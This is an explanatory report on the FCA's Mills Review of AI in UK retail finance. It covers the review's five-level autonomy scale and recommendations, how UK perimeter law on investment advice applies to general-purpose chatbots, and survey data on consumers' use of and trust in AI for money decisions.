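# The FCA's Mills Review and the question of regulating general-purpose AI models (July 2026)

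## What the Mills Review is and what it recommended

The Mills Review is a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) could change retail financial services in the United Kingdom by 2030 and beyond. Retail financial services are those used by ordinary people and small businesses, such as current accounts, savings, loans, mortgages, insurance, pensions and investments. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, published the report on 6 July 2026. Sheldon Mills, who led the work, was the FCA's executive director for consumers and competition and was about to leave. He had earlier helped build the Consumer Duty, the FCA rules that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

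Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, concluded that the rules for firms the FCA already regulates are sound and do not need replacing, but that influence over what people do with their money is moving towards AI tools outside those rules. Mills recommended that the FCA find out how far this has gone and whether the legal boundary of regulation is still in the right place.

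The tools he has in mind run on general-purpose AI models, which are built for many kinds of task rather than for finance in particular. His examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A bank that builds a service on such a model remains responsible to the FCA for that service. But when someone opens ChatGPT at home and asks where to put £10,000, there is usually no FCA-authorised firm involved.

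An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions. A chatbot that lists the best savings rates is giving information, but it becomes an agent if it is connected to a bank account with permission to move money. Mills notes that people in the industry now use the word "agentic" loosely, even for older rule-following software with little autonomy.

### How the Review was made

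The FCA Board commissioned the Review, and Mills says he started in late 2025. The engagement paper opened for responses on 26 January 2026 and closed on 24 February, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), so respondents had about four weeks. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* lists the paper's four themes: how the technology might evolve, what it could do to firms and market structure, how consumers might behave, and whether the FCA's approach to regulation would remain fit for purpose. Wholesale markets, in which financial institutions deal with one another, were out of scope except where problems there might spill over into retail.

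The FCA received 140 written submissions. Mills and his team also held meetings, panels and roundtables with firms, technology companies, academics, consumer groups and other regulators, and compared the approaches of other countries. FCA staff ran focus groups, and in April the research company Yonder Consulting surveyed more than 5,000 people with a day-to-day bank account. Mills counts more than 20 releases of frontier models, the most capable of their time, between the start of his review and the finished report. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) pointed out that MPs had criticised the regulators before the report was published.

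Mills, a serving executive director of the FCA, wrote the Review at the Board's request with a team of FCA staff, and part of his task was to judge a regime he had helped to create. A&O Shearman's *Mills Review sets out recommendations to the FCA on AI* (2026), a law firm's notice to clients, is therefore generous in calling the Review independent. Mills's favourable verdict on the regime does have some outside support. He reports that respondents wanted clarity about how the existing rules apply to AI, and did not ask for different rules. No firm argued for changing the accountability model of the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals in a firm personally answerable for its areas of business. But firms would bear the cost of new rules, so their satisfaction with the existing ones is only modest evidence that those rules are enough.

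### The autonomy spectrum

Much of the Review's argument depends on how much an AI system does without a human. To describe this, Mills uses a five-level scale from a University of Washington paper by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's remaining role. Mills illustrates the levels with examples from savings, which fit together into a single case of a person with money in a low-interest account who wants a better rate.

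| Level | Human's role | What the AI does | What the saver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Explains the features and terms of an account when asked | Searches, compares, decides and switches |
| 2 | Collaborator | Compares savings products and refines the comparison as the saver adds requirements | Shares the search, chooses the account and makes the switch |
| 3 | Consultant | Draws up a plan for switching and asks about preferences, such as how soon the saver will need the money | Answers, corrects the plan and decides |
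| 4 | Approver | Fills in the application and prepares the transfer | Authorises the application and the transfer |
| 5 | Observer | Moves the money within limits the saver set beforehand, and keeps a log | Checks the log and watches the results |

At the third level, "consultant" refers to the saver, because the AI leads the work and asks the saver for guidance.

The risks change further down the table. For a saver acting as an operator, the main risk is a wrong answer, which they still have a chance to catch. Once the AI compares and recommends, its output starts to influence the saver much as advice would, and the saver may rely on it too heavily. A saver acting as an approver depends on good permissions and safeguards, and may know little about what happened before they were asked to sign. When the saver is only an observer, there may be no separate human decision to examine afterwards.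 The saver consented once, in general terms, and if the money ends up in an unsuitable account, it is hard to establish who is accountable and how the saver can recover a loss.

At level 5, Mills's version of the scale leaves the user more control than the original does. Feng and colleagues give the user only activity logs and an emergency off-switch, with no way to give the agent input or change its course. Mills's observer has set boundaries in advance, and in his savings example the AI carries out actions that the human has approved. That agent looks closer to level 4 on the original scale, where the user can specify before the work starts which actions need approval. The Review's levels may therefore not match those used in technical work on agents.

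The two works also differ on what determines a system's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. Mills accepts that firms will have to choose what role humans play, but he treats advancing capability as the main reason systems are becoming more autonomous. He cites research by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of task AI systems can finish unaided has doubled roughly every seven months, and faster more recently. METR measured software tasks at a success rate of about 50%, so its result is weak evidence about when a bank could let an agent move savings unsupervised. If Feng and colleagues are right, a regulator can do more than a forecast of capability would suggest, because it can ask firms to justify the level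 of autonomy they chose.

Mills writes that few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous and that many uses of AI will never pass through all five levels. In his foreword, he doubts that full autonomy would suit either the current regulatory framework or British public opinion. He is more confident about the direction of change than about its speed or end point.

### Findings and recommendations

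Mills expects four shifts in the market by 2030:

- **Firms.** They build AI into almost every function, from customer support and underwriting to compliance and claims.
- **Consumers.** They hand more of their financial lives to agents that act for them within agreed limits.
- **Competition.** Market power may pass to whoever controls the AI through which customers search, compare and buy, and to the suppliers of the models underneath.
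- **Crime.** Fraud and cyber-attacks become faster, cheaper and more persuasive, although defenders can use the same technology.

Mills's conclusion that the framework is sound applies most firmly to the lower levels of autonomy. He finds that the FCA's existing tools work well when the human is an operator, collaborator or consultant, but that difficulties increase when the human is an approver or observer. He thinks certain frameworks will need to adapt beyond level 4.

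The regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not, is under strain much sooner. A chatbot can influence a saver's choices without moving any money, and general-purpose models already do this at the bottom of the scale. This is probably why Mills attaches a timetable of months to his recommendation on the perimeter, while for the rules on firms he mainly wants the FCA to monitor and clarify.

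His seven priority recommendations are:

1. **Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter**, starting with a study of general-purpose models outside it, within three to six months.
2. **Strengthen system-wide coordination and oversight** with other British authorities and international partners, including a joint plan for AI incidents that hit many firms at once.
3. **Monitor the transition to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks**, mainly by clarifying how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply as AI takes over more decisions.
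4. **Scale up the FCA's AI Lab**, which already helps firms test AI, so that the regulator can assess models for itself.
5. **Enable the foundations for agentic finance**, with a framework for authorising and identifying AI agents and holding someone accountable for what they do.
6. **Build an AI-enabled supervisory model**, in which the FCA uses AI to spot problems across firms while human supervisors keep the decisions.
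7. **Develop a public-interest AI service for financial capability**, free to use, which would offer reliable information and guidance on money.

Mills's sixth recommendation would let the FCA's own systems reach the consultant and approver levels, but not the observer level.

### The standing of the recommendations

The recommendations are not FCA policy. Mills addresses his recommendations to the FCA Board and Executive, and he states in the foreword that the decisions rest with those bodies. His wording is mostly cautious. All seven main recommendations ask the FCA to "consider" doing something, and he writes that it "should consider" launching the study of general-purpose models. Some of the detailed text is firmer, such as his statement that the FCA should keep the effect of frontier models on the perimeter under review.

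Some coverage went further than the review. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, emphasises direct regulation, though the summary beneath it is closer to the review's text, saying that Mills thinks the UK should review whether models like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating. Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* went further and said the FCA itself was considering regulation. Specialists made a similar mistake. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) told clients that the FCA "will review" the perimeter within three to six months. John Allan of the Investment Association, quoted in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, spoke of the FCA's "commitment" to secure it. The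 FCA made no such commitment in its statement on publication.

Mills first asks for a study of how people use general-purpose models to manage their money, what harm may follow, and how the present law applies. The FCA would then choose between amending its guidance, recommending that the government change the regulatory perimeter, and leaving things as they are, so the study could lead to no new regulation of AI providers. But the Review is not neutral on the question, because Mills also recommends that, in the longer term, the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers over activities and suppliers that it cannot fully reach today. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright gave a fair summary when he told International Adviser that Mills was not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech but was asking whether the rules need to evolve.

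### The FCA's response

The Board saw a draft on 25 June 2026, at Mills's last Board meeting. According to the minutes (FCA, 2026), members acknowledged the value of the analysis and agreed they needed more time to reflect. The Executive was to study the recommendations over the summer, alongside related work, then return to the Board to agree how to take them forward. The Board wanted only an initial, high-level statement on the day of publication, and left the final wording to the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, and its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi.

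In the FCA's press notice of 6 July, Alder thanked Mills for a "rich, comprehensive report" and said that his work anticipates the fundamental change agentic AI will bring. Alder called the FCA's reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime critical to keeping pace with the technology, and said the recommendations build on work already under way, such as letting firms test their AI with the regulator. Alder in effect endorsed the first half of Mills's conclusion but did not address the second. The statement does not mention the perimeter or general-purpose models, and it does not accept or reject any of the seven recommendations.

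According to the same notice, a publication on good and poor practice in firms' use of AI was due later in 2026. The FCA describes that as parallel work, so it would not count as a response to Mills. The June minutes set no deadline for a response beyond the Executive's study over the summer, and the Board does not appear to have published a formal one by early December 2026.

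## When financial help needs authorisation

The case for extending regulation to general-purpose AI models depends on how much the law already covers them. UK financial law defines the regulatory perimeter by what a business does, and has no separate category for chatbots. A chatbot can do several legally different things in one conversation.

Under section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody may carry on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom unless they are authorised or exempt. Lawyers call this the general prohibition. Authorised firms hold permission from the FCA or, for banks and insurers, from the Prudential Regulation Authority. Exempt businesses usually work under an agreement with an authorised firm. The Treasury lists the regulated activities in secondary legislation, *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* ("the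 Order"). Mills notes that the Treasury defines the regulatory perimeter and that the FCA can recommend changes to it.

The FCA publishes its interpretation of the Act and the Order in its Perimeter Guidance manual (PERG). Courts do not have to follow the guidance, but a business that does can expect the FCA to treat it as having complied.

### The conditions for authorisation

The FCA's *PERG 2 Authorisation and regulated activities* has a series of questions for businesses that are unsure of their position. Special cases aside, a business needs authorisation if all of these conditions hold:

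1. It does something that the Order specifies as an activity, such as advising on investments, arranging deals in them or managing them.
2. The activity relates to an investment that the Order specifies, such as shares, bonds, units in a fund, a personal pension or an insurance policy.
3. It carries on the activity by way of business.
4. It does so in the United Kingdom.
5. No exclusion in the Order applies, and the business is not exempt.

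The business condition is stricter for investments than for most other products. A company that advises on investments meets it only if the advising amounts to a business in its own right. The FCA considers how continuous and how large the activity is, whether it has a commercial element, and how it compares with the company's unregulated work. It treats none of these factors as conclusive. A general-purpose chatbot answers investment questions every day and on a large scale, though its provider could argue that they are a small part of what it handles. Having many users who pay nothing does little to help the provider's case, because the FCA accepts that a free website can be part of a business funded by advertising.

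AI providers have a second possible argument, based on their location. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. In the FCA's view, a company without UK premises can still carry on an activity in the UK through the internet, but it may be able to use an exclusion for overseas persons. The Global City's guide *Do I need to obtain authorisation from a UK regulator* defines an overseas person as one that does not carry on regulated activities from a permanent place of business it maintains in the UK. Both companies have London offices, so whether the exclusion applies would depend on what those offices do.

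Breaching the general prohibition is a crime, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and an unlimited fine. A business has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, and an AI provider would presumably point to whatever it had done to stop its model from recommending particular investments. A breach can also make the offender's contracts unenforceable, as well as, the FCA explains, an authorised firm's contracts that came about through the offender's activities. If a chatbot's recommendation were unlawful and a user acted on it by buying a fund through an authorised stockbroker, the stockbroker's contract could be at risk, although a court may uphold such a contract if it finds that just and equitable.

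### What counts as advice

Article 53 of the Order matters most for chatbots. It covers advice to an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment, along with some related transactions. The FCA's *PERG 8 Financial promotion and related activities* explains this definition phrase by phrase, and two of the phrases largely determine whether advice is covered.

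First, the advice must be about "a particular investment". Advice to invest in Japan rather than Europe, or in fixed-rate rather than floating-rate bonds, is generic and does not need authorisation. Advice to buy, keep or avoid a named company's shares does need it, as does advice to pick one of two named funds. If an adviser praises Japan in general and then recommends a Japanese share, the FCA counts the general remarks as part of the regulated advice.

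The other phrase is "advice on the merits", which separates advice from information. Information consists of facts and figures, while advice contains an element of opinion and in effect recommends a course of action. Accurate facts can still be advice if someone has selected them in a way that tends to steer the decision. The FCA asks whether an impartial observer would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the words as advice. If an investor asks for a recommendation, almost any reply is likely to count as advice, but a factual reply to a factual question usually does not.

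Article 53 leaves out many of the things people ask about most, such as ordinary bank and building society accounts, National Savings products, cash, foreign currency, gold and property. It also omits mortgages, but advising on a regulated mortgage is a separate regulated activity. It does cover some deposits, chiefly structured deposits, whose return depends on something like a share index. It also covers insurance, and the FCA treats even someone buying home contents cover as an investor for this purpose. So a chatbot can tell a saver which bank's easy-access account to open without giving investment advice. If it tells the same person which home insurance policy to buy, it may be giving regulated advice, provided the other conditions hold, which for insurance include the business acting for remuneration.

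### A wider test for unauthorised businesses

The definition of advice is wider for unauthorised businesses than for most authorised ones. Part II, *Specified Activities*, of the Order narrows article 53 for any firm already authorised for some other regulated activity. Such a firm gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, meaning one it presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. The full definition applies to everyone else, and the FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments* states that it does not matter whether their advice is personal.

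In the FCA's worked examples, an investment platform with the right kind of authorisation can publish a list of "best buy" funds on its website without permission to advise, because every visitor sees the same list regardless of who they are. If a company without that authorisation publishes the list, it is likely to be regulated advice. The same goes for ranking funds by the publisher's own view of their riskiness or value. Repeating a widely used star rating from an unconnected third party, without endorsing it, is usually only information.

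In 2015 the FCA and the Treasury launched the Financial Advice Market Review to look for ways of making the UK's advice market work better for consumers. According to a 2018 FCA paper on its guidance, respondents said that uncertainty about what counted as a personal recommendation deterred some firms from helping customers make their own decisions. Firms already under supervision now have the freedom to offer such help, but an AI provider outside the perimeter does not. The text of the law therefore leaves the provider less free than a bank to comment on named investments.

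Mills writes that regulated advice "involves personal recommendations based on individual circumstances". That describes the test for most authorised firms, but it is too narrow for the companies whose position he wants the FCA to study.

### Other kinds of help

Advice is one of several kinds of help that the law distinguishes, and the need for authorisation differs between them.

| Kind of help | What it involves | Is authorisation needed? |
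|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts, with no judgement about what the person should do | No |
| Guidance | Help with a decision that stops short of regulated advice, such as generic advice or narrowing down the options | No |
| Targeted support | Suggestions on pensions and investments designed for a group of customers with characteristics in common | Yes, with a specific permission |
| Regulated advice | Advice on the merits of a particular investment or, from most authorised firms, a personal recommendation | Yes |
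| Arranging | Making arrangements for someone to buy or sell a particular investment, or with a view to people doing so | Yes |
| Financial promotion | Inviting or inducing someone, in the course of business, to engage in investment activity | An authorised firm must make or approve it, unless an exemption applies |

Targeted support is the newest of these, and the FCA has not yet revised PERG to reflect it. Under targeted support, an authorised firm can, for example, tell a customer what people in a similar position might do with a pension pot, without fully assessing the customer's finances. Mills points out that these suggestions remain general, whereas a chatbot can draw on whatever the user has told it.

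The narrow form of arranging covers someone whose involvement is important enough that the transaction would not happen without it. The broad form covers arrangements made with a view to other people trading, and could in principle catch a lot of publishing and web hosting. An exclusion therefore protects a business that merely enables the parties to communicate. The FCA puts weight on the word "merely", so a website is likely to lose this protection if it agrees to carry a broker's promotion and then endorses the broker, puts its own brand on the service or negotiates special rates for its readers.

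Section 21 of the Act separately covers financial promotion, with the same maximum penalty. A communication is a promotion only if a reasonable observer would think it was meant to persuade or incite someone to invest, so purely factual material is not a promotion. This rule goes further than the rule on advice in one respect, because it applies to anyone who communicates in the course of business. An AI provider could not escape it by showing that its investment advice is not a business of its own. Even generic advice can be a financial promotion if it is persuasive enough.

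### Five cases

A chatbot that explains how an individual savings account (ISA) can hold cash or investments tax-free is giving information. The FCA takes the same view even when a firm writes to its own customers about the tax benefits and their unused allowance, provided it does so neutrally. If the user asks which ISA to invest in, naming a stocks and shares ISA is likely to be advice. Article 53 does not cover recommending a cash ISA, because it is an ordinary deposit.

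**The chatbot compares cash with shares in general.** It might say that shares have usually grown faster than cash over long periods but can fall sharply, and that someone who needs the money next year should keep it in cash. The last part is an opinion, so the answer is advice in the everyday sense. But it names no particular investment, and generic advice needs no authorisation. The answer could become a financial promotion only if its purpose were to persuade the user to invest.

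**An AI model reads uploaded statements and names a fund.** The FCA's closest worked example is an online questionnaire about a customer's finances, objectives and experience, which an algorithm uses to suggest a portfolio. If an unauthorised firm offers this, it is giving regulated advice. If the algorithm suggests only percentages for asset types or industries, without naming investments, the advice is generic and unregulated.

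A chatbot could therefore read three years of bank statements and advise the user to put 60% of their savings in shares and 40% in bonds, and the advice would still be generic. If it also names a fund to buy, the advice is no longer generic, although the name makes little difference to how much the answer depends on the user's circumstances or how far they are likely to rely on it. On content alone, the case with a named fund is fairly clear, because the user is a potential investor, the fund is a particular investment, and the answer recommends buying it. It is less clear whether the business condition is met, whether the overseas exclusion applies, and whether the AI provider is the one giving the advice.

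**A chatbot links to a platform for commission.** A chatbot might suggest an online investment platform and link to it, with the platform paying the AI provider for each customer who trades. Recommending the platform is not regulated advice, because the FCA does not treat advice on which stockbroker to use as advice on the merits of a particular investment. A link that shows only a name or logo is not a financial promotion either, but surrounding text that encourages people to invest may be.

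The main risk is that the AI provider will be carrying on the regulated activity of arranging. The FCA regards commission based on the amount of regulated business as a sign that a website is making arrangements with a view to people trading. The exclusion for merely enabling communication can still apply when a commission is paid, but probably not if the chatbot has also recommended the platform. Two other exclusions cover introductions. One applies to unpaid introductions to an authorised firm, so a commission normally rules it out. The other permits payment, but only for introductions that lead to independent advice or independent investment management. It could therefore cover an AI provider paid for sending people to an independent financial adviser, but not one paid for sending them to a platform where customers place their own orders. Neither of these two exclusions is generally available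 for insurance.

The commercial terms and what the chatbot says around the link determine how clear the outcome is. If the link leads to an ordinary savings account, the rules on arranging investments do not apply, and the main question is whether the message is a deposit promotion, for which there are separate exemptions.

An AI agent that moves cash from one savings account to another is not advising on investments or arranging deals in them. Separate legislation, the Payment Services Regulations 2017, governs businesses that start payments from a customer's account. The Mills Review finds that the payment framework assumes a human will approve each transaction.

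If the agent uses the money to buy units in a fund, it is well within the FCA's regulatory perimeter. Someone who brings about a purchase is arranging it, and the FCA considers that a service does more than pass on an order if it adds something of value, such as checking that the order is complete. An agent that has discretion to choose investments under a standing mandate comes close to managing investments, which is another regulated activity. It may not be giving advice, however, because the FCA considers that a discretionary manager who changes a portfolio without recommending anything to the client is not advising.

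It is less clear who is carrying out the activity. A company that sells an investing agent as a service appears to be the person arranging or managing. The answer is less certain if a user gives a general-purpose agent their own login and tells it what to buy, since the user could be seen as dealing for themselves with a sophisticated tool. PERG does not settle who pays when such an agent makes a mistake.

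### Who is giving the advice

A model is not a legal person, so if its answer is advice, some company or individual has to be the adviser. The nearest guidance, from 2016, covers software that produces signals to buy, sell or hold particular investments. The FCA generally treats such signals as advice from "the person responsible for the provision of the software". That description fits OpenAI when someone uses ChatGPT directly, but if another company builds a money-coaching app on OpenAI's model and offers it under its own name, it fits that company better.

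An exception applies if users have enough control over the settings and inputs that the signals are really their own work. AI providers could try to rely on it, since a chatbot discusses funds only when asked and its answer depends on what the user typed. The argument seems weak for an ordinary user. A trader who sets a program to flag any share that falls by 10% has chosen the rule that produces the signal, whereas someone who uploads their statements and asks where to invest has supplied facts and left the judgement to the model. In its 2018 guidance on websites that filter products, the FCA already described complex processing of a customer's answers as opinion and skill, "albeit automated".

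Providers might also try to rely on the exclusion for newspapers, broadcasts and regularly updated information services. It applies when the service's principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to buy or sell investments. A general-purpose assistant could easily pass that test. But it is doubtful that an answer written for one user belongs in the same category as a newspaper column, and PERG's guidance on software predates ChatGPT.

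### Whether a disclaimer matters

Chatbots often add that their answers are not financial advice. A disclaimer can affect whether an answer legally counts as advice, because the test is what the customer could reasonably have understood. *A word of 'advice'*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, quotes a High Court judge who considered that a reply to a request for a recommendation is likely to be advice "unless there is an express disclaimer". RPC adds that the ruling would not bind the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints.

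The FCA is more sceptical. In its view, a firm that tells a customer an investment would suit their needs is still making a recommendation even if it says it isn't, and legalistic wording is unlikely to be enough. It wants firms to explain prominently how limited the service is and that customers could end up with unsuitable products. This guidance covers personal recommendations by authorised firms, so it does not apply directly to an AI provider, but the same reasoning does. A small-print disclaimer would do little if a chatbot had read someone's statements and told them which fund was best for them, though it would help more if the chatbot had compared several funds in neutral terms. A provider is in a much safer position if its model declines to choose between named investments than if the model chooses one and adds a disclaimer.

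### The FCA's position and the challenge to it

EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. The article also reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" in a speech on 19 October. Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026) quotes her as saying the answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear".

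In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), the solicitor Gareth Fatchett had already disputed the FCA's conclusion that users of general-purpose models are not receiving regulated advice, arguing that it "deserves serious scrutiny". His firm tested the conclusion by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He concedes that there are legal complications.

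Fatchett has a point about the wording of Article 53, which does not distinguish between tools built for finance and general-purpose tools. Whether it applies depends on what the advice is about and who receives it. The FCA's distinction may still be defensible on other grounds, because a company that offers a general assistant is less obviously in the business of advising on investments, and its users may have less reason to think they are getting professional advice. Those grounds are open to dispute, and they get weaker if a provider advertises its chatbot as a help with money or lets users connect bank and investment accounts. The FCA's position is best understood as a regulator's reading of an unsettled point, and a court could disagree with it.

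### How the Review describes the two boundaries

Mills assesses the perimeter and the boundary between advice and guidance separately, at each of his five levels of autonomy.

| Human's role | Regulatory perimeter | Boundary between advice and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operates effectively: AI provides information | Operates effectively: the distinction is clear |
| Collaborator | Increasing complexity: AI outside the perimeter shapes how people compare and rank options | Operates effectively: the distinction is clear |
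| Consultant | Emerging pressure point: personalised recommendations resemble regulated activity but may fall outside | Increasing complexity: advice-like answers may appear at scale, often outside regulation |
| Approver | Pressure point: AI may influence decisions without oversight | Pressure point: continuous recommendations may resemble regulated advice |
| Observer | Potential mismatch: AI platforms may become the main gateway to financial services | Potential regulatory arbitrage: autonomous financial management may operate outside regulated advice |

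Mills considers the activity-based perimeter broadly sound because it applies whatever technology a business uses, but he sees three pressures on it. General-purpose tools may influence consumers without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. Regulated firms may have to compete with platforms that have similar influence and fewer obligations. As AI providers introduce referral deals, paid placement and similar arrangements, the kind of business the FCA regulates may become established outside the perimeter before oversight adapts. He has not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business.

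His assessment agrees with the ISA case at the operator level but seems too optimistic at the collaborator level. A general comparison of cash and shares does not need authorisation, but an AI at this level can also rank named funds, and the FCA's own examples suggest that an unauthorised business that ranks funds on its own judgement is giving regulated advice. For investments, the difficulty starts one level earlier than the Review's table indicates.

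The chatbot that names a fund belongs at the consultant level, and Mills writes that recommendations at this level "may sit outside the perimeter". The content of its answer meets the test for advice in the FCA's guidance, so if the recommendation does fall outside, it must be because of the business condition, the adviser's identity or an exclusion. Regulated firms told Mills that they cannot offer similar personalised support while unregulated platforms can. As written, the law gives unauthorised companies less freedom than authorised ones, so the firms' complaint is largely about how the FCA applies it.

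At the two highest levels, whether authorisation is needed depends on what the agent is handling. Mills is right that an agent managing someone's money may not be giving advice, but an agent that buys and sells investments is probably arranging or managing them, and both activities need authorisation. The more an agent does with investments, the easier it is to identify a regulated activity, though it becomes harder to establish who is responsible.

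Mills illustrates the autonomy spectrum with a person moving money to a better savings account. The rules on investment advice do not apply to that at any level of autonomy, so an AI provider could come to influence where millions of people keep their cash without ever giving regulated investment advice. Some people misled by the AI might have a claim under general consumer law, but Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission paper which found that the effectiveness of that law in AI cases can depend on the context.

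## How people use AI for money decisions and how good the answers are

The main evidence on how people in the UK use AI for money is a survey the FCA commissioned for the Review, with full results in Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. Yonder Consulting questioned 5,026 adults online between 21 and 29 April 2026, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability. The survey covered only people with a bank account, which excluded about 2% of UK adults. FCA researchers ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds in March, which helped them design the survey.

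Quotas make a sample resemble the population on the chosen characteristics. But everyone in this sample had joined an online panel, and people who join panels may be more willing than others to use AI. The margins of error below account for chance but not for this possible bias.

### How many people use AI for money

Two-thirds of the sample (67%) use AI for some purpose, but far fewer use it for money. Yonder asked about tasks such as budgeting, saving and reviewing investments. Of the 92% of respondents who did at least one of these, 16% used AI to help, which is about 15% of all adults. Mills at one point misstates this as 16% of all UK adults, or about 9 million people. Adding people who used AI only when shopping for a financial product brings the total to 900 respondents, or 18% of the sample.

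More seriously, Mills applies the figure to general-purpose apps, but Yonder asked about any "AI-enabled tool", which could include a budgeting app or a bank's own chatbot. The survey therefore doesn't show how many people use tools outside the regulatory perimeter for these tasks.

Other surveys give very different totals. City AM's *The Debate* cites a Lloyds Banking Group figure that more than 28 million people, over half of UK adults, had used AI tools for a financial task in the last year. Lloyds counted any use in a year, while Yonder asked about current use. Lloyds was also about to launch its own AI assistant. The consumer organisation Which? found in September 2025 that 17% of 4,189 adults relied on AI for financial advice. Regular use is probably closer to one adult in six than one in two, although many more may have tried it.

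Among the 769 respondents who used AI for a financial task, 72% had it summarise or explain information, 61% had it suggest what they should do based on information they gave it, and 24% had uploaded personal data such as bank statements. Mills describes current use as mainly assistive, and few people have handed over control. But most of these users already ask for suggestions suited to their own circumstances, and a suggestion to buy a particular investment may legally be advice.

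### Which decisions they use it for

Yonder also asked which financial products people had shopped for, taken out or switched in the past 12 months, and whether they had used AI to help. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Product | Shopped for or used it (all 5,026) | Used AI, of those | Margin of error | Respondents who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
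| Savings accounts | 32% | 15% | ±2 points | about 240 |
| Current accounts | 19% | 21% | ±3 points | about 200 |
| Investments | 10% | 34% | ±4 points | about 170 |
| Vehicle insurance | 37% | 8% | ±1 point | about 150 |
| Pensions | 5% | 29% | ±6 points | about 75 |
| Debt advice | 2% | 45% | ±10 points | about 45 |

The 45% figure for debt is the most striking and the least reliable, because it covers only the 2% of the sample who had sought debt advice, or about 100 people. For a random sample of that size, the usual 95% margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 55%. The result also depends on which group is counted. Among all people managing debts, whether or not they had sought advice, 17% used AI.

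Mills concludes that demand is strongest where decisions feel complex or high-stakes. This conclusion holds without the debt figure, because the gap between investments and savings accounts is much too large to be due to chance. In absolute numbers, however, more people used AI for savings accounts than for investments, so the largest group of users was asking about a product that the rules on investment advice mostly don't cover.

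Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% of them said they compared the AI's answer with information from other sources, and between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so these groups can overlap. The figures are self-reported, and some of the samples are small, with fewer than 200 people for investments.

### Trust and beliefs about protection

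Of all respondents, 26% think tools like ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagree. Only 1% call them completely reliable. Among the 900 who have used AI for finance, 57% find it reliable. Mills reports the 26% as people who trust these tools for financial advice. That is slightly stronger than Yonder's question, which also covered information, so it could include people who would rely on ChatGPT to explain how an ISA works but not to choose one.

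Among people who use AI for any purpose, three-quarters trust it to explain things clearly and 71% trust it to give useful guidance, but only 23% trust it to avoid giving misleading information. Many evidently find it useful while expecting it to be wrong at times.

Yonder then described someone who gets advice about investment options from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and asked what that person could do if something went wrong. The possible answers included a right to have a complaint considered fairly and access to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Of the respondents, 40% correctly chose neither, 39% did not know, and 21% chose at least one form of protection that does not apply.

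Using AI for finance does not seem to make people better informed about whether they are protected. Of those who have done so, 39% answered correctly and 41% wrongly believed they had some protection, about twice the share in the whole sample. Many focus group participants also assumed that safeguards were already in place.

Respondents were nonetheless worried. When Yonder presented a list of 12 risks, 68% were highly concerned about misuse of their data, 67% about being left unprotected if something went wrong, and 65% about a few large companies having too much power over people's finances. Mills infers that people's concerns centre on accountability, incentives and protection rather than technical performance. The data hardly support that distinction, since almost as many respondents (62%) were highly concerned about mistakes that cost money. The average respondent was highly concerned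 about more than eight of the 12 risks, which looks more like general unease than a ranking.

### Four attitude groups

Mills divides the sample into four groups by how confident people are in using AI and whether they trust it to say when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them.

| Group | Share of all respondents | Confident in using AI? | Trusts AI on its own errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
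| Sceptics | 43% | No | No |
| Cautious | 31% | Yes | No |
| Optimists | 19% | Yes | Yes |
| Over-reliant | 7% | No | Yes |

Yonder's "over-reliant" label is a prediction, because Yonder sorted people by attitude and did not measure whether anyone relied on AI too much. A more informative comparison in its report covers people who use AI at least monthly, of whom 1,114 trusted it on its own errors and 1,575 did not. Among the trusting users, 51% would let AI manage money autonomously, compared with 21% of the others. They were also about twice as likely to believe, wrongly, that they could complain if its advice failed (39% against 18%).

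### Willingness to hand over decisions

Yonder gauged demand for AI services that hardly exist yet by describing three versions of a hypothetical service to each respondent. The service performed one of five tasks, such as managing insurance or moving money between accounts.

- **Assistive:** the AI reviews accounts or documents and makes recommendations. Of all respondents, 36% would definitely or probably use it.
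- **Agentic:** it can also act, but asks permission each time. This falls to 30%.
- **Autonomous:** it acts by itself within instructions or goals set beforehand. This falls to 20%.

These correspond roughly to the consultant, approver and observer levels on Mills's autonomy spectrum. Insurance was the most popular subject, and moving money between accounts was the least popular.

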